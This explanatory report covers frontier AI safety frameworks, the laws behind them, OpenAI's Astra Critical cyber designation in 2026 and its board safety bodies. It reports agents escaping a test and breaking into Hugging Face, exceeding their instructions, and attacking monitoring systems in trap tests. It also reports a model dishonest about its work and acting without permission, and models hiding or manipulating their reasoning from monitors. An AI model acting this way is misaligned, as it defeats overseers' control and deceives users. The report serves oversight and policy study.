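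The new system also sets time limits. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, being unsure whether an alert is false would be a reason to stop, if the monitor had rated the alert as severe.

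After the wiki report, OpenAI said in a post quoted by Gizmodo that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents. On September 16 it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company was also introducing a new internal process for raising safety issues.

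OpenAI already had reporting deadlines under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it has signed. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web pointed out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category, and that these reports go to regulators, not the public. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

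## Frontier safety: the definitions in company frameworks and the laws behind them

The European reporting categories that fit OpenAI's wiki incident so poorly are part of a wider set of laws on severe harm from AI. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to show how it complies with these laws. The framework defines severe harm using a number of deaths and a dollar amount. Another definition OpenAI uses sets the threshold at least 40 times higher.

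### What OpenAI counts as severe harm

In its framework, OpenAI defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models. This includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The model need not be the only cause, since a person may carry out the attack. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, 51 deaths linked to 51 unrelated conversations would not meet this threshold.

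OpenAI currently applies the definition to four categories of risk:

| Category | What it covers | How far OpenAI has got |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Making large, sophisticated attacks easier or more damaging | Three tiers of ability |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people make, obtain or use such weapons | Three tiers, mainly about biology and chemistry |
| Harmful manipulation | Influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns | No tiers yet |
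| Loss of control | Models that people cannot reliably direct, change or shut down | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

Loss of control includes a model evading its developer's controls, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. However, nobody died in that incident, and the losses were presumably far below $1 billion.

In cybersecurity, for example, a Tier 1 model gives help that people could find in public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model, with the right tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Tier 3 if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal.

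OpenAI places a model in a tier by first running automated tests with threshold scores set in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, while a high one only suggests that the model may have it. Staff then look at other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw the ability out. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get the model to perform.

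Before a release, staff have to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. They consider the scale and probability of harm, judge whether the safeguards match it and allow a safety margin. They also have to record foreseeable conditions that might invalidate their justification. For example, if the case for release depends on a filter that blocks hacking requests, staff should reopen the decision when someone finds a reliable way around it.

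However, OpenAI does not put a number on "acceptable". Its framework does not specify what probability of contributing to 51 deaths would be too high, whether one in ten or one in a million. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, it sets a threshold for damage but not for probability.

### Why one company has several definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if these mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, the thresholds are 40 and 200 times those in the governance framework. OpenAI set the thresholds this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It deals with lesser harms in other parts of its safety work.

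The two documents also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. The governance framework pairs 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death. On the same lowest reading, the Preparedness Framework pairs 2,000 people with $200 billion, or $100 million per person. OpenAI almost certainly did not intend either ratio to put a dollar value on a life. But staff comparing a cyberattack with a disease outbreak could get different answers depending on which document they used.

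Each document has its own purpose:

| Document | Purpose | Definition of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | To guide OpenAI's own decisions about the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond the law | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Frontier Governance Framework | To show how OpenAI meets its legal obligations | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
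| AI Safety Incident Response Plan | To help staff identify, grade and handle incidents | Definitions "optimized for operational decision-making" that cover many types of incident |

When OpenAI (2026) announced the governance framework, it called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation for how it defines and manages the most serious risks. But OpenAI acknowledges in the governance framework that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

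The response plan needs a broad definition that is quick to apply, because an engineer who gets an alert at night cannot work out whether the incident might have killed 50 people. Lawyers can decide later whether the company must report what happened. OpenAI's procedure follows roughly this order, with staff assessing and investigating an incident before they compare it with the legal criteria.

The definitions are harder to reconcile on manipulation. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely under its Preparedness Framework if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with existing tools (such as those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria, so it dropped persuasion from the framework shortly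 before the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's governance framework listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks.

The two documents set different standards, so they don't contradict each other. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with manipulation, and it has no manipulation tier to check a model against before release. A frontier-safety team could therefore work under a document that names manipulation as a systemic risk and still have no manipulation test result that would stop a release.

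The Preparedness Framework has stricter rules about development than the governance framework. OpenAI's two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", closely match Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whether or not it plans a release. The governance framework mainly covers deployment and has no equivalent rule.

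The difference began to matter in practice in 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company judged Critical, for its hacking ability. OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework by then. It said the document mostly dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

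### The laws behind the numbers

OpenAI's figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead, and companies can show that they comply by signing its code of practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

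| Law | How bad the harm must be | Which harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A significant impact on the EU market, with no number of deaths or dollars | Effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale |
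| New York's RAISE Act | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in the 2025 bill; amendments later brought it close to California's definition | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and crimes by models with little human involvement |

OpenAI's governance framework takes its numerical thresholds and the phrase "foreseeable and material" from California's SB 53, and its four risk categories from the European code. It includes manipulation because the European code does; SB 53 does not list it.

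OpenAI's definition does not exactly match California's. OpenAI counts deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An incident with 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries would exceed SB 53's threshold but not the number in OpenAI's document. OpenAI could still treat it as severe, because its definition only "includes" incidents with more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's cyber category is broader than SB 53's, because it covers a criminal who uses a model as a tool, while SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

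The European definition differs most from the others because it doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. A flattering chatbot that worsened the mental health of many thousands of people would have trouble meeting California's test, but it might meet the European one if regulators accepted that the harm came from the model's advanced capabilities. These laws also apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework has no such threshold.

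Companies had written their own frameworks before these laws existed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these voluntary documents served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and Europe. Companies now write new documents to comply with the laws.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that under SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises, because a published maximum probability of disaster gives the state something to check and a promise of "appropriate" safeguards does not. This incentive may also explain why a company would keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate, voluntary document.

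### Why companies measure capability instead of probability

How much harm follows when a model crosses a capability threshold depends on who wants to misuse it, as well as on the safeguards. In a very simple version, the expected number of extra successful attacks in a year is

$$E = N \times (p_1 - p_0) \times q$$

where $N$ is the number of groups that try, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their chances of success without and with the model's help, and $q$ is the chance that a group gets past the safeguards. Suppose that 20 groups try each year, that the model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and that one group in ten gets past the safeguards. The result is 0.018 extra attacks a year, or about one every 56 years. If 200 groups try, it is one every five or six years. The model has the same ability in both cases and would cross the same threshold.

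These numbers are invented, and developers use thresholds mainly because the real numbers are unknown. Nobody has a good estimate of $N$, which could change quickly. A company cannot run an experiment to find it, but it can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work. OpenAI includes measurability among its five criteria for this sort of reason, and notes that past deployments provide little evidence about harms that have never happened.

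Even the measurements are uncertain. In a 2024 change to its policy, Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to determine how large a safety buffer it needed between current models and a threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to build safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI expects that it will be difficult to make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict.

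Stelling and colleagues, whose standard comes partly from those industries, acknowledge that AI risk management is young but still think companies should state the most risk they will accept. A company that does not state a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see it. A stated limit would also show when a company had weakened its standards.

The lack of accidents supports both positions. Aviation built its safety record partly by learning from crashes, which gave it data that AI developers lack. But if the first serious accident with an advanced model could be irreversible, developers cannot wait for such data. A rough probability range would be better than nothing, provided the company publishes its reasoning and nobody mistakes the range for a measurement. If OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of its four categories,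 as it has said, it already has estimates it could publish.

### What triggers action at four companies

Anthropic also has more than one definition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for risks such as a threat to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems. Separate compliance documents address the numerical thresholds in California's SB 53. An event that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but not obviously so under the policy.

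The version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. The first two cover models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. For new weapons, Anthropic has in mind harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The third concerns models that could sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely, and the fourth concerns automating research. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

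Anthropic's research threshold shows how hard it is to define a risk in measurable terms. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed, with two years' progress made in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If the usual yearly improvement is equivalent to nine times as much computing power, the threshold is an improvement equivalent to 81 times as much (nine times nine) in one year.

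Anthropic changed the wording in July after staff asked whether this part of the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research but overall progress stayed constant. The company decided it would not, because other factors might keep cancelling out the acceleration. This is sensible because the company wants to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means AI could do a great deal of the research without crossing this part of the threshold.

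The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Tests are meant to give warning before a model reaches one of these levels. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework started by describing disasters involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, then considered how much a model would help someone cause them. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these disasters, and would not release one that gave significant help without going that far.

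| Company | What triggers action | Does it set a maximum probability? | Can competitors' conduct affect safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds, or tiers | No, though it estimates probability for three categories | Yes, under published conditions |
| Anthropic | Four thresholds, followed by an argument about the level of risk | No | Yes, with extra disclosure and approval |
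| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels | No | Yes, adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta | How much a model contributes to a disaster scenario | No | Indirectly, through the word "uniquely" |

Under Meta's wording, its model no longer uniquely enables a disaster if another company releases a model that enables the same one. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in their thresholds for biological weapons by comparing a model with older tools. OpenAI compares it with what was available in 2021, and for new weapons Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore cannot make their models look less capable, though it can still affect which safeguards they consider sufficient.

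### When a competitor's model changes the answer

The argument for considering competitors begins with marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a terrible attack is 1% without advanced AI. One poorly protected model raises it to 2%, and a second, similar model raises it only to 2.1%, because most attackers could already use the first. The marginal risk from company $i$ is

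$$\Delta_i = R(\text{all models}) - R(\text{all models except } i\text{'s})$$

Each company's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, so each can truthfully call its contribution small. Together, though, they have more than doubled the risk, which rose by 1.1 points even though the two marginal risks add up to only 0.2. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. This example shows how that could happen without anyone being dishonest.

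OpenAI has tried to guard against this by setting conditions for lowering its own requirements. It may lower them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

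The last condition prevents OpenAI from matching the least careful company, but still allows it to be only slightly more careful. Other companies' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguards review, with fewer restrictions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it normally considers the baseline risk from those models, among other factors. The public conditions apply when OpenAI formally reduces its requirements, but it is unclear whether they also apply when it judges existing safeguards good enough because a rival's are worse.

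According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

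In the policy, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The revised policy still includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will try to match it but might not delay a launch to do so.

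None of these promises covers the situation that motivated the change, in which rivals are close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but that is a weaker commitment. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Anthropic has added some protection against using marginal risk as an excuse. If it relies partly on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how this influenced its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major part of the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute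 terms, even if the marginal risk is small.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Even if Anthropic is right that a pause by one company would do little good, the revision could still make its next commitment harder to trust.

The competition argument is strongest when another company would quickly provide the same dangerous ability to the same people. It is weaker for a company at or near the frontier, because its release may give others the ability or incentive to follow. The company making this judgment also loses revenue if it decides to wait.

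### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four groups and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Their study is narrower than the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators across six areas of company practice, but more detailed on the frameworks.

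Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
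| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more informative than the median, which could be low simply because the researchers expected too much of a young industry. An overall ceiling of 54% means that a company could score three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already made. The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries and immature science is a poor excuse. For instance, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The ceiling for analysing risk is much lower, which fits the developers' claim that some of the methods do not exist yet.

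Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The researchers found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not identified. Their frameworks concentrate on categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so there may be no team responsible for finding a new kind of harm.

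The scores have several limitations, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Scoring involves judgment, and the study credits companies for commitments whether or not they keep them. A company that behaves carefully but writes little down would score badly. The benchmark was also partly the researchers' own work, since one of them, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal it follows. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 revision and OpenAI's governance framework, so its scores do not cover either document.

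The researchers concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final say.

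## Frontier safety in practice: OpenAI's Astra model in 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had gone above High, the next level down. Within a month, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached Critical and began releasing it with restrictions.

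### What Critical means

For cybersecurity, Critical closely matches Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance framework, so a Critical model can, roughly, attack many well-defended systems without human help. High is the level below Critical. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, but for a High model only before release. This makes sense because a model that is very good at hacking can do damage before it has any customers. A thief could copy its weights, or the model could attack other systems during training, when a filter on customers' requests would not stop it. On September 1, OpenAI said its safeguards for Astra had to cover both criminals using the model and the model acting without authorization, and that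 the second danger also applied inside the company.

### From a test result to a launch

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late July | After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 7 | It said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
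| August 18 | It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
| August 28 | It restarted the large run |
| September 1 | It judged that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release |
| By September 6 | It began rolling the model out as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again |
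| September 28 | It confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The case for calling Astra Critical was based on several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

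In assessments led by human experts, Astra also built an attack that could take over a computer when its browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

The definition requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI described only a few. It may have tested more, but it seems to have leaned towards caution. It had also started applying stricter rules 25 days earlier, when it could say only that Critical was possible. If it had waited for a firm finding, Astra would have spent most of August under weaker controls.

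The decision to release Astra depended on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

The calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on the model's refusals alone, even though real attempts are not independent. A request that gets past the refusals still has to get past separate filters and account monitoring.

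To test for danger from the model itself, OpenAI modified the hardest ExploitGym tasks so that models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its product safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, though OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about.

### What the designation changed for other teams

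OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra or cyber models. Researchers lost access to some of their tools, and many projects had to wait until engineers moved them to more isolated environments, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Monitoring also took more computing power. Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI extended its new monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. The first monitors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would need roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a team with a fixed supply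 of chips would use about one in six for monitoring.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company does not plan to pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek also expected customers to wait longer between releases. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and then two more models that month, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Longer waits were not obvious at that point.

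The product team had to launch a model that would sometimes interrupt honest customers. OpenAI warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. These interruptions would look like faults on a product dashboard. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex, the company's coding tool, might be able to review the action and continue, but tasks in an outside developer's software would stop.

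Security professionals had the most to gain from Astra's new abilities, but not all of them could use those abilities at launch. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the most advanced features went first to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people defending computer systems. By November 5 it had announced a specialized product, GPT-6 Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

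The launch also depended on judging users, as trust-and-safety teams do. OpenAI refused a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk, and its monitors assessed more of their activity together. If OpenAI misjudged an account, it could block someone repairing a hospital's network or help someone attacking the network.

### The version OpenAI did not release

Less than four weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes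 using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

News reports agree that OpenAI held the model back but differ on whether it was delayed or cancelled. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release it. "Cancelled" seems more accurate, since Zeff reports that the company would work on the safety of future models instead.

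Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and the results that counted against the model came from tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people want. This made it a frontier-safety concern about the model's behaviour, which did not depend on showing that the model would be more dangerous if criminals used it. The phrase "security concerns" is therefore also misleading if it suggests that the security team stopped the launch.

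A product team could easily have seen one of the same changes as an improvement. Jain said the model had become more persistent, and customers usually want an agent that keeps working without stopping often to ask questions. But an agent can persist by solving a problem or by ignoring a limit, and a measure of completed tasks may count both as successes.

The decision also shows how much OpenAI's launch checks had changed since the sycophancy failure. After that failure, the company promised to let deception block a launch, and it later gave up a more capable model partly because of deception.

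### What the threshold did not measure

A Critical rating describes what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do or whether the company can contain it. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High when it took part in the Hugging Face break-in. In OpenAI's later trap tests, it behaved far worse than the model rated Critical, so someone relying on the ratings alone would have watched the wrong model more closely.

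A company that relies on capability ratings can also put its monitors in the wrong places. Before the break-in, OpenAI mostly monitored staff use of its most advanced models and its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company had not monitored the model that escaped because it underestimated what the model could do. Better capability tests might have helped, but so would a rule requiring monitors on any model with access to tools.

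Other failures that year required much less skill. Agents swapped tips on a wiki that anyone could edit. Beaumont reports that OpenAI also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases accessing government websites without authorization. These cases fall outside the Critical definition, since an agent can misuse a website without being able to break into a well-defended one.

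In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said the models in the Hugging Face case had moved "beyond the intended boundaries despite existing controls". This is accurate, but it emphasizes the boundaries, and GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty towards users would remain a problem however well the model was contained.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what capability ratings miss, but Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on one form of it, reading a model's chain of thought, was "progressively diminishing". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) explains that advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and that some models can finish complicated tasks without writing any. The newer monitors that look at internal activity may help, since they do not depend on written reasoning.

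### The staged review of November 2026

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's staff and release to outsiders. A model has to pass one review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases. It had already argued on September 28 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Under that proposal, the first decision would come well before there is a product to launch.

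Most parts of the process seem to respond to something that had gone wrong:

| Part of the process | What OpenAI requires | Earlier gap |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training without live internet access, and monitoring that can stop a job | Agents escaped from a test, and staff let the test continue after an alarm |
| Review before staff use | Evidence that the model is aligned, followed by close monitoring | The High level required safeguards only before release, so employees could use a powerful model earlier |
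| Review before release | Protection against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour, for large numbers of users | In 2025, tests for deception and users' reactions to a model's personality did not reliably stop a launch |
| Incident response and disclosure | Procedures for handling and reporting incidents | OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until journalists reported it |

The research stage has the most specific rules. A training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Staff can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

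The automatic stop is probably more important than the faster switch. In June 2026, staff received an alarm about the hacking test and decided not to stop it, so a faster switch would have made no difference. An automatic stop takes that decision away from tired or overconfident people, but only for behaviour the monitor can detect.

The review before staff use matters more now that models do more than answer questions. Kahn reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Employees give such agents access to code and internal systems, so a badly behaved model could do harm long before a review at public release.

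OpenAI could still judge its own evidence too generously at either review. Two days before it published the process, it announced that the outside organizations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The plan in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. The arrangement should give the assessors a better view than METR had in the Hugging Face investigation, when it got only a few days on site.

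### Whether the framework worked

The most favourable reading is that OpenAI defined a danger level in advance, found that a valuable model might have reached it, and slowed its release. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI also acted while the evidence was uncertain, when a company under commercial pressure would find it easiest to put off acting.

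The dates make it hard to credit the framework with all of this. OpenAI staff said at a security conference earlier in the week of the August 7 announcement that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security. OpenAI said on September 1 that its two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune (2026) also linked the two. OpenAI would probably have paused training after the break-in even if Astra had been mediocre at hacking.

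The framework had also failed to prepare OpenAI for models near its Critical level. That level had existed since 2023, yet when a model approached it, much of OpenAI's research could not meet the security standard the company thought such a model needed. A company that seriously expected to reach Critical would have built research environments that met the standard while its models were still at High.

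The limits on customers are better evidence that the framework affected OpenAI's decisions. No customer was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so fixing its causes would not have required OpenAI to withhold Astra's best hacking features from paying users. The framework, however, did require the company to address possible criminal use of those features. It therefore seems to have shaped the release, while the incidents did more than the framework to interrupt training.

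It is also unclear how much the delay hurt OpenAI. The company had not announced a release date for Astra, and only about a month passed between the first warning and the rollout. Some of that time would have gone into ordinary testing.

A research model gained limited internet access in September despite the August improvements, which suggests that they were not enough. But OpenAI responded more firmly than it had in June. In its second training pause, it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

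## Who can delay a launch: OpenAI's safety bodies and their reorganization

In August 2026 OpenAI cited its Preparedness Framework as the reason for slowing development of Astra, Axios reported. Under the framework, the staff who know most about a model's dangers recommend whether to launch it, but they cannot stop a launch themselves. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board can overrule the leaders.

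### How a concern reaches the board

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared several companies' procedures as they stood in late 2025. OpenAI's formal process started with a Capabilities Report on what a model could do. For GPT-5, this report combined OpenAI's own tests with outside assessments. The Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several parts of the company, concluded that one version of the model had reached the High threshold. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, then described the protections in a Safeguards Report.

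The group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders decide what to do with its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about these decisions and can reverse them. Employees can read summaries of the group's findings, subject to confidentiality limits, and report suspected violations of the framework. OpenAI promises to track and investigate each report.

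This route works best for a concern that belongs in one of the two reports. The testers who found the April 2025 ChatGPT update "slightly off" may not have had such a report to contribute to.

In her Musk v. Altman testimony about OpenAI's earlier Deployment Safety Board, former employee Rosie Campbell argued for using the full process even when the danger looks small. She did not think the model in question was a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

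### What the board committee has done

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman among its members. By September he had left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. The Decoder listed the other members as Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

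The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that the committee, part of the nonprofit's board, could require protections and halt a release. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

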